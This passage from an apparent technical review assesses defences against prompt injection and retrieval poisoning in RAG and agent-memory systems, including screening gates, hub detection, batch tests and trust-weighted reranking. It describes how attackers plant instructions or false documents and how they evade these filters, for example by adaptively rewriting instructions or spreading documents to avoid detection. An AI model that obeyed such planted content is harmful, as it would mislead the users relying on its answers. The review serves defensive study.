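| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis without its language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
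| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

In the paper's table, the version of Aegis with 83.2% recall on indirect injection flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing trigger words. Another version flagged only 1.5% of these sentences but had 62.0% recall. Both flagged far fewer than the DeBERTa classifier, which flagged more than two in five. The paper's abstract presents the 83.2% and 1.5% figures together, although they belong to different versions.

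All 155 detections behind the 62.0% figure came from the search for secrets, because many of the test attacks contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. The rules written to find injection caught none of the indirect attacks, so an indirect attack without such a string would probably have passed every stage before the language model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 alone had higher recall than the full pipeline, with the same false positive rate. The pipeline's main advantage is speed, since its first three stages take tens of microseconds per text, while the DeBERTa classifiers take about 200 milliseconds. An operator can run those three stages on every document and use the language model only for documents from open channels.

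### Decision models as gates

A decision model is a cheaper alternative to a full language-model judge. It takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and scores each answer without writing any text. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested several such models on retrieved passages. The best was Kev-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It scored each passage on whether the text instructs an AI and whether the text is filler or engineered to mislead.

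The injection test used forum-style web pages built for 1,000 questions, with an instruction inserted into the page relevant to each question. The basic defence removed hidden page elements, normalised unusual characters and prompted the answering model to cite its sources. The table shows the effect of adding a gate to this defence. The false positive column gives the share of harmless pages with instructions for human readers, such as how-to guides, that the gate removed.

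| Defence | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | None |
| Basic defence | 13.6% | Not measured |
| Basic defence and Kev-4B, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Basic defence and Kev-4B, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Basic defence and a 70-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.3% |

The 2.2% is 4 pages out of 186, and the harmless pages came from only eight templates, so the rate could be quite different on a real website. The large judge stopped almost every attack, but it removed many more harmless pages, took about 15 times as long per passage and cost ten times as much. Some of the other decision models were unusable, including one that scored attack pages lower than other pages more than half the time.

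Kev-4B did better with a page's original HTML (AUROC 0.94) than with the extracted text (0.87). Cleaning a page before screening it can even help the attacker. In one type of attack, invisible characters broke up the instruction so badly that the answering model followed it on only 1 of 109 pages. After normalisation removed those characters, the model followed it on 35. The gate should therefore read the original page, even if the answering model gets a cleaned one.

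Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested an adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrote the instruction on each of 200 pages up to eight times, receiving the gate's score after each attempt. All the rewritten pages scored below 0.35, so the gate let them through. But only 3.5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions against the same defences, as rewrites that no longer sounded like a command to an AI mostly failed.

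Defenders have an advantage in screening for injected instructions because the wording that makes a model obey an instruction also makes it detectable. A false statement doesn't need such wording, and can be just as convincing when written in the same plain style as an honest document.

In the second test, which dealt with low-quality content, Ghadamyari and Habibi took 200 web search questions with ten genuine passages each and added up to 20 pages of generated clickbait per question. Kev-4B scored 96% of the clickbait above 0.7, but only 1.2% of the genuine passages. With all 20 clickbait pages present and no gate, answer accuracy fell from 84% to 28%.

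Accuracy was 83% when the gate screened all the candidates before the system chose ten passages, but 23% when it screened only the ten already chosen for the answer, which left an average of 0.8 passages per question. A gate that only removes passages has to screen more candidates than the answer will use, or run before indexing, so that enough good passages remain.

The gate could recognise the clickbait by its style. The test doesn't show that Kev-4B would catch a sober, well-written page with one wrong number, even though one of its questions was about text designed to mislead.

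### Plain false statements

Aegis, the pipeline that refused none of the 360 false notes Karunanidhi planted, was worse at catching false facts than planted instructions, and a second system shows a similar drop. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions within a document, and compares each document with the others retrieved with it. They tested it on general-knowledge questions with four kinds of poisoning.

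It caught every document with an added instruction, 53% of those with an added statement that contradicted the original, 20% of those altered with false qualifiers or hedges, and none of those in which the attacker only replaced a name or number. Each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, so even where it caught none, its true recall could be as high as 20%. The order of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages, since Giri and colleagues found the same order in repeated runs.

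Accuracy is a poor measure here. The detector scored 85% accuracy on the replaced names and numbers but caught none of them. About 85 of the 100 samples were clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored the same.

Karunanidhi generalises from his result, arguing that no filter can reliably recognise a false statement from its text alone, because telling true from false generally requires outside information. His experiment can't establish this. The one pipeline he tested looks for instructions and secrets, so one would expect it to find no false statements. He acknowledges that the general claim rests on argument rather than measurement.

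The argument is strong for private facts. Suppose another user really has 15 Spotify playlists and stores a note identical to the planted false one. A filter that checks only the note's text must classify both notes the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, even with a larger model or more training.

The argument is weaker when false documents differ from honest ones in some other way, for example because one careless attacker wrote them all to the same template. A filter can then catch them without knowing any facts, but only until the attacker changes the template, as the test with the deleted questions showed.

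It is also weaker for public facts, because a language model used as a judge has outside knowledge from its training. One text planted by Zou and colleagues states that Apple released the iPhone SE in April 2015. A model that has learned the correct date, March 2016, could flag the text without looking anything up. Karunanidhi's judges had little chance to use such knowledge because he used notes from personal-assistant conversations, and he tested his stand-alone judges only on injection. His result is therefore close to the worst case. A judge told to look for factual errors might do considerably better on an encyclopedia, though neither he nor Giri and colleagues measured this.

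Even so, a judge's own knowledge is least useful for checking private or recent information, which it is unlikely to include and which is often the reason for using retrieval. The judge may also flag a true document as wrong because the facts have changed since it was trained. For example, if a building regulation was amended after the judge's training, both the genuine amendment and a forged one would contradict what it had learned. Its disagreement is therefore a good reason to send a document to a human reviewer, but not to reject it automatically.

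Giving the judge a search tool or a trusted database would help with recent facts. The judge would then be comparing the document with other sources, so its verdict would depend on whether those sources were correct and whether the attacker could have planted them too.

### When poisoned documents are rare

If a judge model screened every document, the number of legitimate documents it flagged would be a larger problem than the cost. At the prices Ghadamyari and Habibi report, a 70-billion-parameter judge could read 100,000 passages for about $15.

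Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, 20 of them poisoned, and a filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Those rates would be excellent for detecting plain false statements.

| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 20 | 99,980 |
| Flagged by the filter | 16 | About 1,000 |
| Let through | 4 | About 98,980 |

Only about one flagged document in 64 is poisoned. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged document, finding the 16 poisoned ones takes about 85 hours, and 4 more that weren't flagged remain in the collection. If the company deletes every flagged document to avoid that work, it loses about 1,000 legitimate documents.

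*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a different kind of poisoning detector, lists this problem among its limitations. In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.016% for there to be only as many false alerts as real detections.

Few published tests are large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Karunanidhi used two sets of 750 ordinary texts, and some filters flagged none of them. By a standard statistical rule, no false positives in 750 texts shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.4%. Showing that it is below 0.016% would take nearly 19,000 clean texts with no false positives.

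The company can get a better result from the same filter by using its provenance records. Suppose all 20 poisoned documents are among 2,000 that came from outside the company. If the filter runs only on those 2,000, it still catches 16 poisoned documents but flags only about 20 harmless ones. Nearly half of the flagged documents are poisoned, and a reviewer can check them all in three hours. But the filter would never check poisoned documents from an insider or from a source wrongly recorded as internal.

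False positives are also more common in some subjects than in others, although the example assumes they are spread evenly. A computer security manual contains many phrases that look like attacks, so a filter that flags 1% of ordinary documents could flag a much larger share of the manual. The company should therefore test any filter on a sample of its own documents, including those most likely to look suspicious, before letting it reject anything automatically.

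## Screening groups of documents for coordinated poisoning

A filter that checks each document separately can't detect that ten new documents all make the same claim. Planted documents can show signs of coordination, such as resembling one another, arriving together or all ranking for the same question. Most tests for these signs use embeddings rather than the text itself, so a document can't pass them just by being fluently written.

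### Hubs and the gate that rejects them

A single document can also stand out by the number of questions it matches. In a large set of embeddings, a few documents, called hubs, are close to far more questions than the rest. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can also make one, so a single false document can reach many users. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier image-search experiment in which one planted item was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

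Habler and colleagues built a scanner that looks for hubs in an existing index. They tested it by planting ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In both collections, nine of the ten items it ranked most suspicious were planted hubs, and its top 20 included all ten. But a hub added between scans can mislead users until the next scan, so Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, checked items before they entered the index.

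Their gate keeps a set of n reference questions, q₁ to qₙ. For each question qᵢ it stores τᵢ, the similarity score of the document currently in k-th place. A new document d enters that question's top-k only if it scores higher than τᵢ. The gate counts how often this would happen:

h(d) = (number of reference questions with Sim(qᵢ, d) > τᵢ) ÷ n

It admits the document if h(d) < θ and quarantines it otherwise.

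To set θ, Pathak and Sharma scored 5,000 random honest documents and chose the value that flagged 1% of them. With 5,571 reference questions (500 of them computed topic centres) and k = 10, this gave θ = 0.0007, or about four matches. The average document had only about half a match, because the reference questions' 55,710 top-ten places were spread across 100,000 documents.

The gate caught every planted hub in the main test. When the hubs had to be actual text instead of bare embeddings, it caught 91% on average and 79% in the worst of five runs. It flagged 1.1% of legitimate definitions and overviews, even though these might be expected to match many questions. But it also flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents retrieved most often, and some of those are presumably among the most useful in the collection.

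Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, so someone has to check the source. Their figures suggest that raising the threshold, θ, would also help. Ninety-nine per cent of the natural hubs matched about 16 reference questions or fewer, while the planted hubs in the main test matched roughly 370 on average. A higher θ could release most natural hubs and still stop the strongest planted ones, but it would let weaker planted hubs through.

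### How ordinary documents fill one question's results

The gate works against an attacker who wants one document to reach many questions. Pathak and Sharma excluded attacks on a single question and attacks that use several documents together.

If ten new documents are each closer to one question than any genuine document is, they fill that question's top ten results, however large the collection is. They don't need to match many other questions, so each one gets a low hub score, like a normal document on a narrow subject.

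Even a partial takeover does a lot of damage. On SciFact, when Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question, the ranking quality of a retriever combining keyword and semantic matching fell from 0.465 to 0.183.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma tested their own gate against the attacks they had previously excluded. They used 100,000 documents on finance, medicine, science and nutrition, and assumed that the attacker knows the embedding model, the reference questions and θ. Over five runs, ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the ten places in the search results for the target question. On a live index, which uses approximate search to save time, they took 9.9.

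The gate was weakest on questions unlike those in its reference set. A single document aimed at one question passed the gate for 60.9% of the less typical questions and 38.4% of the more typical ones.

To see whether this changed the answers, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten fluent documents for each target, all giving a made-up code as the correct answer. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten. The answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, then gave the code for 88% of targets, compared with 0% without the planted documents. A perplexity filter flagged none of them.

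The model would almost never produce the made-up code by chance, so coincidental matches should have little effect on the measurement. But the model is small, and the attacker controlled its entire context, leaving no genuine document to compare with the code. The 88% may not hold for larger models or when the attacker controls only part of the context.

### Testing a batch before admission

Since each document looks ordinary by itself, Pathak and Sharma next tested documents that arrive together. One test measures how similar each document is to the others in its batch. The other counts how often they match the same reference questions:

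cor(d) = Σᵢ M(d,i) × (Aᵢ − M(d,i))

M(d,i) is 1 if document d would enter the top-k for reference question i, and 0 otherwise. Aᵢ is the number of documents in the batch that would enter the top-k for question i. A document that would enter the top-k for two reference questions, along with the same three others from the batch, scores 6.

Honest uploads can also produce high scores. When a company adds 50 pages about a new product, for example, the pages are similar and match the same questions. Pathak and Sharma therefore set both thresholds to flag 1% of honest bulk uploads on a single topic.

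The similarity test caught every plain attack. The attacker could evade it by making the documents less alike, and they still took every place. The shared-question test caught many of these less similar groups, but not all.

| Admission defence | Places taken out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Hub gate alone | 10 |
| Hub gate and similarity test, attacker adapts | 10 |
| Hub gate and both batch tests, attacker adapts | 4.5 |
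| Same three tests, general web collection | 7.8 |
| Same three tests, rebuilt for five embedding models | 7.6 to 9.3 |

Even with stricter thresholds, the attacker still took about 4.5 places in the results at every false positive rate up to 10%. The loss disappeared only at a setting that flagged every honest single-topic upload. Pathak and Sharma did not report how often the model would repeat a false claim when the attacker held 4.5 places, so the 88% figure doesn't apply here.

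A batch test must also cover the whole batch. Large systems often split an index across several servers, and if each server tests only the documents it receives, an attacker can evade the test by sending one document to each. The servers therefore need to share a record of recent additions.

### Searching the whole collection for similar groups

An operator can also compare all the stored documents with one another, which doesn't depend on when or where they arrived. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, link each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keep only the unusually strong links, those with a similarity above

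τ = μ + 2.5σ

where μ is the average similarity of the sampled links and σ is their standard deviation. They then flag every set of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. One or two planted documents can't form such a set by themselves.

Across six collections, CleanBase flagged about 2% of honest documents on average. It missed an average of 0% to 34% of malicious documents, depending on the attack. Removing the flagged documents from the HotpotQA collection cut the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues from 97% to 6%.

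False positives are still a problem at scale. In a test on Natural Questions with 500 planted documents, CleanBase flagged about 48,000 legitimate documents, or 1.8% of 2.68 million. Jin and colleagues found that deleting these legitimate documents barely affected the system, because others contained the same information. Such duplication is plausible for Wikipedia but much less so for a company's internal files, where only one document may contain the answer.

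Similarity tests face the same trade-off when they compare two documents at a time. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, generated groups of six passages that support one false answer in different words. A filter for shared words caught every group of near-copies but none of the reworded groups. An embedding filter caught 98.6% of the reworded groups at a setting that also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs on the same topic. With a stricter similarity threshold, it flagged 1.8% of honest pairs and caught 85.8% of the reworded groups. When the threshold was strict enough to flag only 0.2% of honest pairs, it caught 2.0% of the reworded groups.

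The reworded groups were also more persuasive. When Lee and Kim planted six of the ten passages in the context, the model gave the false answer 22.8% of the time if the planted passages were reworded and 4.0% if they were near-copies. Removing near-copies therefore stops the less effective version of the attack.

Jin and colleagues concede that some attackers can largely evade CleanBase by using fewer or less similar documents, but they found that this also makes the attack less successful. Pathak and Sharma's results fit that trade-off, since attackers who evaded their batch tests lost about half the places. The two teams disagree about whether the remaining damage is tolerable, and neither paper settles the question.

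### A limit on what embeddings can reveal

Pathak and Sharma argue that better batch tests would not solve the problem, and they support this with a result they call Proposition 1. It covers any defence D that decides whether to flag a batch from only two inputs, the embeddings of the documents in the batch and the reference questions. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches on one topic. For every such defence:

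recall(D) − FPR(D) ≤ TV(A, B)

FPR is the false positive rate. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV were 0.05, a test that flags 1% of honest batches could catch at most 6% of attacks.

The proof is short. "The test flags this batch" is an event, so its probability under A can't differ from its probability under B by more than TV. An attacker who can choose between versions of the attack, written A_δ, will pick the one that most resembles an honest upload. This gives:

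recall(D) ≤ FPR(D) + min_δ TV(A_δ, B)

The proposition assumes that D's verdict depends only on those two inputs and possibly on chance, and that the attack and honest batches contain the same number of documents. It also applies to a test of single documents if one flagged document is enough to flag its batch.

The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, but it severely limits defenders only if TV is close to 0, which depends on real uploads. Pathak and Sharma tried to find out whether it is by training the classifier that caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. They trained it on thousands of batches, with every measurement they thought a batch test could use.

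That figure depends heavily on what counts as an honest upload. When the honest batches were existing documents in their natural positions, including niche topics, the classifier separated them from attacks perfectly (AUROC 1.00). It fell to chance (0.46) only when Pathak and Sharma constructed the honest uploads by moving the embeddings of real topic groups to the kind of location where an attack would be. A genuine upload on a new subject could land there, so they consider this the fair comparison, but they did not measure how often this happens. If such uploads are rare, an admission test could do far better than 4.2%.

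The experiment also doesn't prove that TV is near 0. The separation a classifier achieves is only a lower bound on the TV between two distributions, so another classifier might succeed where one fails. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that embeddings alone are a weak basis for deciding which documents to admit.

The abstract extends the limit to every ingestion-time filter, but the definition doesn't support a claim that broad. The proposition doesn't cover source-identity checks or factual checks, both of which can run before indexing. If the operator admits only documents whose hashes are in a manifest, ten unapproved documents fail however ordinary their embeddings are. Factual checking compares a document's claims with a trusted database, which requires the document's text and outside information. A check that the proposition doesn't cover may still be ineffective, as was the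 perplexity filter that flagged none of the fluent documents.

### Whether anyone else's questions retrieve the new documents

Pathak and Sharma propose using demand as the signal, which can be observed only when people use the system. If a town council uploads ten pages about a new recycling scheme, many of the residents' questions about collection days, bin colours and fees will retrieve them. Ten pages planted to answer a single question would be retrieved for that question and almost no other.

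For each question, the detector therefore measures what share of the top-k documents entered the index recently and how many other questions retrieve the same group of new documents. It flags a question when new documents dominate its results and few other questions retrieve them.

Pathak and Sharma attacked 300 target questions and added 300 honest uploads on new topics, which 714 ordinary questions retrieved. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught all of the attacks, while the best admission-time classifier caught 4.2%. These results are not fully comparable because the classifier flags uploads and the detector flags questions, so the 1% is a share of honest uploads for the classifier and of ordinary questions for the detector.

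The detector also has no record of demand for a document until someone asks a question that retrieves it, so the first people to ask the target question may get the false answer. When only one question has retrieved a new document, an honest upload looks as suspicious as a poisoned one. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the detector needs recent questions, but they did not measure how many it needs.

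Some legitimate topics never attract many questions. If a hospital adds several pages about a very rare disease and one doctor asks about it, the pattern resembles an attack. The test used 714 questions, or about 2.4 for each legitimate upload, so many of the uploads may have had little demand, but Pathak and Sharma give no separate false positive rate for those on the rarest topics. Small organisations would face this problem more often, since most of their documents may attract only a few questions a year.

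An attacker could also fake demand by asking extra questions. Pathak and Sharma mention this, along with attacking popular questions, spreading the documents over several questions, and adding them slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, but they tested none of these evasions. The attacker adapted to the batch tests but not to the demand detector, so the 100% result shows that the signal exists but doesn't show that it would still work against an attacker who knows about it. Counting the number of different people who ask, instead of the number of questions, would make demand harder to fake on a system with verified accounts, but it would help little on a public chatbot that anyone can use anonymously.

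An exploratory study of another usage signal had much weaker results. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) compared how often sensitive and harmless questions retrieve each document, and flagged documents that appear almost only for the sensitive ones. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, this caught 16.7% of planted documents in a collection of security discussions and 66.7% in a Wikipedia collection. The samples were small, and the attack, signal and false positive rate all differ from Pathak and Sharma's, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they are a reason for operators to test any usage signal on their own collections.

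### Checking the retrieved documents for a coordinated group

A defender who can't wait for demand data can look for a suspicious group in the results of the first question. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, call their version of this defense CoordGuard. They planted three differently worded passages for each question, and the system passed the top five passages to the model. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. When all three did, planted passages were the majority, which defeats methods that rely on most passages being unpoisoned.

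CoordGuard gives each pair of retrieved passages, i and j, a weight:

W(i,j) = S(i,j) × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

S(i,j) is the similarity between the two passages, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their similarities to the question. The weight uses the smaller of sᵢ and sⱼ, so a pair gets a high weight only if both passages are relevant. CoordGuard links the pairs whose weights are unusually high for that question. It then scores each linked group by its similarity, relevance and size, and removes the group with the highest score.

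The table gives results for Natural Questions. Attack success covers only questions for which at least one planted passage reached the model.

| Setting | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always remove the top group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Remove it only when its score is unusually high | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The always-remove setting reduces the system's accuracy by two-fifths when there is no attack, because legitimate passages about the same fact also resemble one another. In 80% of the cases where it made an answer worse, the evidence came from a single source, and CoordGuard had removed the passages containing it. The more selective setting, which used a different embedding model, avoids most of that loss but lets through about twice as many attacks.

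The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the type of question. On HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from more than one article, always removing the top group reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. CoordGuard is least effective when just one planted passage reaches the model, because a single passage doesn't form a group.

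## Ranking retrieved documents by trust in their source

CoordGuard compares the retrieved passages with one another but does not use information about their sources. If the system recorded each document's source on arrival, it can also rank documents from trusted sources higher when a question comes in.

Aegis, Karunanidhi's memory system, does this by default. It retrieves more notes than it needs, then sorts them again by a score that adds trust to similarity:

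score(m) = w_s × sim(q, m) + w_t × τ(m)

Here sim(q, m) is the similarity between question q and note m, τ(m) is a trust score from 0 to 1, and the weights w_s and w_t set how much each counts. The full formula also has terms for a note's age, past usefulness and other provenance data. The analysis below treats those terms as equal for all notes.

### Why trust in a channel is not a judgement of truth

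Aegis gives each note a trust score based on the channel it came through. Web pages, tool output and notes from other AI agents count as untrusted and score 0. Notes of unknown origin score 0.5, and the user's own conversations normally count as internal, which scores 0.7.

Trust scores are practical because the system can assign them based on the channel a statement arrives through, without knowing whether the statement is true. For the same reason, they can only be a rough guide to accuracy. If a user misremembers the library's Sunday hours, the wrong hours get a score of 0.7, while the correct hours from the library's website get 0.

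Judging trust from a document's wording is riskier still. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, first estimated a statement's reliability from how certain it sounded, and a confidently worded falsehood scored 0.96 out of 1. Singh then used the lower of the source's score and the wording's score, so confident wording could not raise a statement above the level of its source. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, this rule kept attack success at 0%, compared with 100% for simpler memories.

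An assistant's summary of an untrusted web page must keep the page's low trust score, as with Patil's rule for text assembled from several documents. Otherwise, any false claim in the summary is retrieved later labelled as the assistant's own work. Singh describes the tracking this would need but did not build it.

Some systems also lower a document's trust score as it ages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gradually lowers the trust scores of stored entries and ignores any that fall below a threshold. This works better for facts that change, such as opening hours, than for permanent ones, such as a date of birth.

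### How much similarity trust can outweigh

Suppose a genuine note g and a planted note p compete for a place in the context. The genuine note ranks higher when:

w_s × sim(q, g) + w_t × τ(g) > w_s × sim(q, p) + w_t × τ(p)

Putting similarity on one side and trust on the other, then dividing by w_s, gives:

sim(q, p) − sim(q, g) < w_t × (τ(g) − τ(p)) ÷ w_s

The left side is the attacker's similarity advantage. The right side is the margin, the largest advantage that trust can outweigh. (The sentence introducing this inequality in *Utility Under Attack* has the two notes the wrong way round, but a figure caption states it correctly.)

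In Karunanidhi's test, the genuine notes were internal and the planted ones untrusted, so their trust scores differed by 0.7. He tried Aegis's default weights and a second pair that gave trust more influence.

| Setting | Similarity weight | Trust weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 |
| Raised trust weight | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.7 ÷ 0.45 = 0.544 |

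The planted notes reused the wording of the question, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. This advantage is larger than the first margin but smaller than the second. For example, a genuine note might have a similarity of 0.50 and a planted one 0.82. Under the original weights, the genuine note scores 0.405 and the planted one 0.492, so the planted note ranks higher. With the raised trust weight, the genuine note scores 0.470 and the planted one 0.369, so the genuine note ranks higher.

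The margin also depends on how cautiously the system labels incoming documents. If it had labeled the planted note "unknown" instead of "untrusted", the trust gap would have been only 0.2. Even with the raised weight, the margin would then have been 0.156, too small to stop the same attack.

### Results with the two settings

Karunanidhi ran both settings on the 120 questions from his poisoning test, with the same three planted notes per question.

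| Setting | Correct answers | Accuracy | Planted share of context | Planted note ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 102 of 120 | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust ranking | 36 of 120 | 0.300 | 20% | 100% |
| Attack, original default | 38 of 120 | 0.317 | 20% | 87% |
| Attack, raised trust weight | 57 of 120 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Karunanidhi's own company had released a product with the original default setting, which he had chosen by intuition. The setting produced two more correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). It moved a genuine note into first place for some questions, but all three planted notes still reached the model.

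The raised weight helped, but the system still answered 45 fewer questions correctly than it did without an attack. One reason is that the margin compares two notes at a time, while the context has room for 15. In the example above, the planted note scores 0.369, which beats any genuine note with a similarity below 0.276. It loses first place but still reaches the model unless at least 15 genuine notes have a similarity above 0.276. On average, about 1.3 planted notes per question reached the model.

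### When harmless or true content is untrusted

Only the planted notes were untrusted in that test, so the trust label identified them perfectly. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections for the same questions, in which genuine notes were also untrusted.

| Collection | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, and many harmless notes are also untrusted | 0.317 | 0.700 |
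| Not poisoned, but the notes containing the answers are untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 |

In the first collection, harmless untrusted notes made up 18.7% of the total and planted notes 1.2%, so about 94% of the untrusted notes were harmless. Trust ranking still worked, but Karunanidhi had chosen the harmless notes from those that contained no evidence for the answers. Pushing them out of the context therefore removed no evidence and got rid of some distractions, so he treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

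In the second collection, trust ranking alone caused the drop in correct answers, from 103 to 5. It reduced the share of questions for which evidence reached the model from 99% to zero. The model declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is better than giving a false answer but equally unhelpful to someone who needs the correct one. An attacker could exploit this to hide genuine content from users by making it arrive through an untrusted channel.

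Neither collection represents ordinary use, because untrusted notes hold none of the needed evidence in one and all of it in the other. Karunanidhi expects losses between these extremes to grow in proportion to the share of evidence in untrusted notes, so a system with 10% of its evidence there would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. He did not measure this, and the loss could be larger for questions that need several pieces of evidence, since one missing piece can spoil the answer.

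In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of several memory defences when nobody is attacking, using 255 questions about five long conversations and running each test three times. One defence asked a language model whether each retrieved memory looked trustworthy, without showing it the question or the memory's source. This defence dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer who examined 50 of the dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two.

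Accuracy did not measurably change, though the data are consistent with a fall of up to 2.6 percentage points. The study also included a check that blocks text from anyone but the user, but it never blocked anything because all the text in these conversations counted as the user's. It is therefore still unknown how much ranking by source would hurt performance in ordinary use.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work well in these conditions. He tested only two weights, so a weight between them might still be useful for a system whose evidence is mostly trusted. His conclusion is more convincing where some of the evidence is untrusted. A planted note and a genuine untrusted note have the same trust score, but the attacker wrote the planted one to be closer to the question, so it ranks higher at any weight. A weight large enough to exclude it from the context also excludes the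 genuine note.

### Capping the share of untrusted documents

Karunanidhi proposes a cap on how much of the context untrusted documents may fill. The system would take documents in order of similarity, but once the untrusted ones had filled their share, it would take only trusted ones. He did not build or test this.

Suppose a software company's assistant passes ten documents to the model, at most two of them untrusted. The company's manual pages are trusted and posts from its public forum are not. A customer asks about an error that only one forum post explains how to fix. The table shows what reaches the model if that post is more similar to the question than any manual page, and what happens when an attacker plants five posts that are even more similar.

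| Situation | Without a cap | With a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | The genuine post and 9 manual pages | The genuine post and 9 manual pages |
| Five planted posts | 5 planted posts, the genuine post and 4 manual pages | 2 planted posts and 8 manual pages |

Without an attack, the cap leaves the solution in place, whereas a large trust weight might have removed it. During the attack, the cap cuts the poison fraction from 50% to 20%, however many posts the attacker plants. But the planted posts fill both places reserved for untrusted documents, so the genuine post drops out. Reserving space therefore protects genuine evidence only if an attacker doesn't fill that space first, although Karunanidhi argues that a quota cannot eliminate such evidence.

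The size of the cap would also be hard to choose. In his main test, he planted only three notes per question, so a cap of three would have changed nothing and a cap of one would have kept out two. But in the collection where the evidence was untrusted, untrusted notes filled half of the context without trust ranking, and a cap of one would have removed most of them. A strict cap therefore suits a system whose trusted documents can answer most questions by themselves.

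Like trust ranking, a cap depends on correct labels, because a planted document labelled as trusted doesn't count towards it. It also needs spare candidates to fill the empty places, just as the decision-model gate needed them.

### Multiplying similarity by trust

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a document's similarity score by a trust value for its source type instead of adding the two. They set the trust values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government documents down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

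With multiplication, the margin becomes a ratio. A trusted document stays ahead as long as:

attacker's similarity ÷ trusted document's similarity < trusted source's value ÷ attacker's source value

An AI-generated page would outrank a peer-reviewed article only if it were more than three times as similar to the question (0.95 ÷ 0.30 = 3.2). But a user-generated fake outranks a genuine page from an unknown source if both are equally similar to the question.

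The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were written to mislead. For each question, the system retrieved 15 candidates, reranked them and kept five.

| Measure | Similarity only | With source values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five on the right topic | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of the top five that was misleading | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Across all ten questions, reranking reduced the number of places taken by misleading documents from 16 to 14 out of 50. Their share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that reranking sometimes pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which let a misleading one move up. A shortage of well-rated documents on the topic could have the same effect, because even a large penalty can't remove a document from the top five if there is nothing better to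 replace it.

The larger improvement was in relevance, which is little evidence of greater safety, because a document counted as relevant if it matched the topic and the test did not generate any answers. Ten questions are also too few to establish a difference between 16 and 14, and the researchers call the results exploratory. All the misleading documents in the main test carried low-rated source labels. Misleading documents with falsely improved labels were harder to push down the ranking.

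A formula can also put so much weight on the source that nothing else matters. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores each retrieved document as follows and discards it if the result is below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency with the other documents + 0.20 × relevance

An approved source has a source value of 1, so its documents score at least 0.45 and always stay, even if they contradict everything else. This protects a lone correct document, but it also protects a false one with a forged label.

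*MIRAGE* (2026) deliberately limits the influence of the source. It scores claims instead of documents, mainly by the number n of independent sources that support each one. The support term is log(1 + n), so the first supporter adds 0.69. The difference between the most and least trusted web domains adds at most 0.35, so a trusted domain cannot make up for having no support. The third supporter adds only 0.29, so the paper's description of the source term as smaller than the gain from one additional supporter is true only for the first two.

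### Learning which sources to trust

All these methods need someone to set the trust values in advance. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, which instead learns them from the documents each source returns. It is designed for questions sent to several separate collections, such as those of different hospitals.

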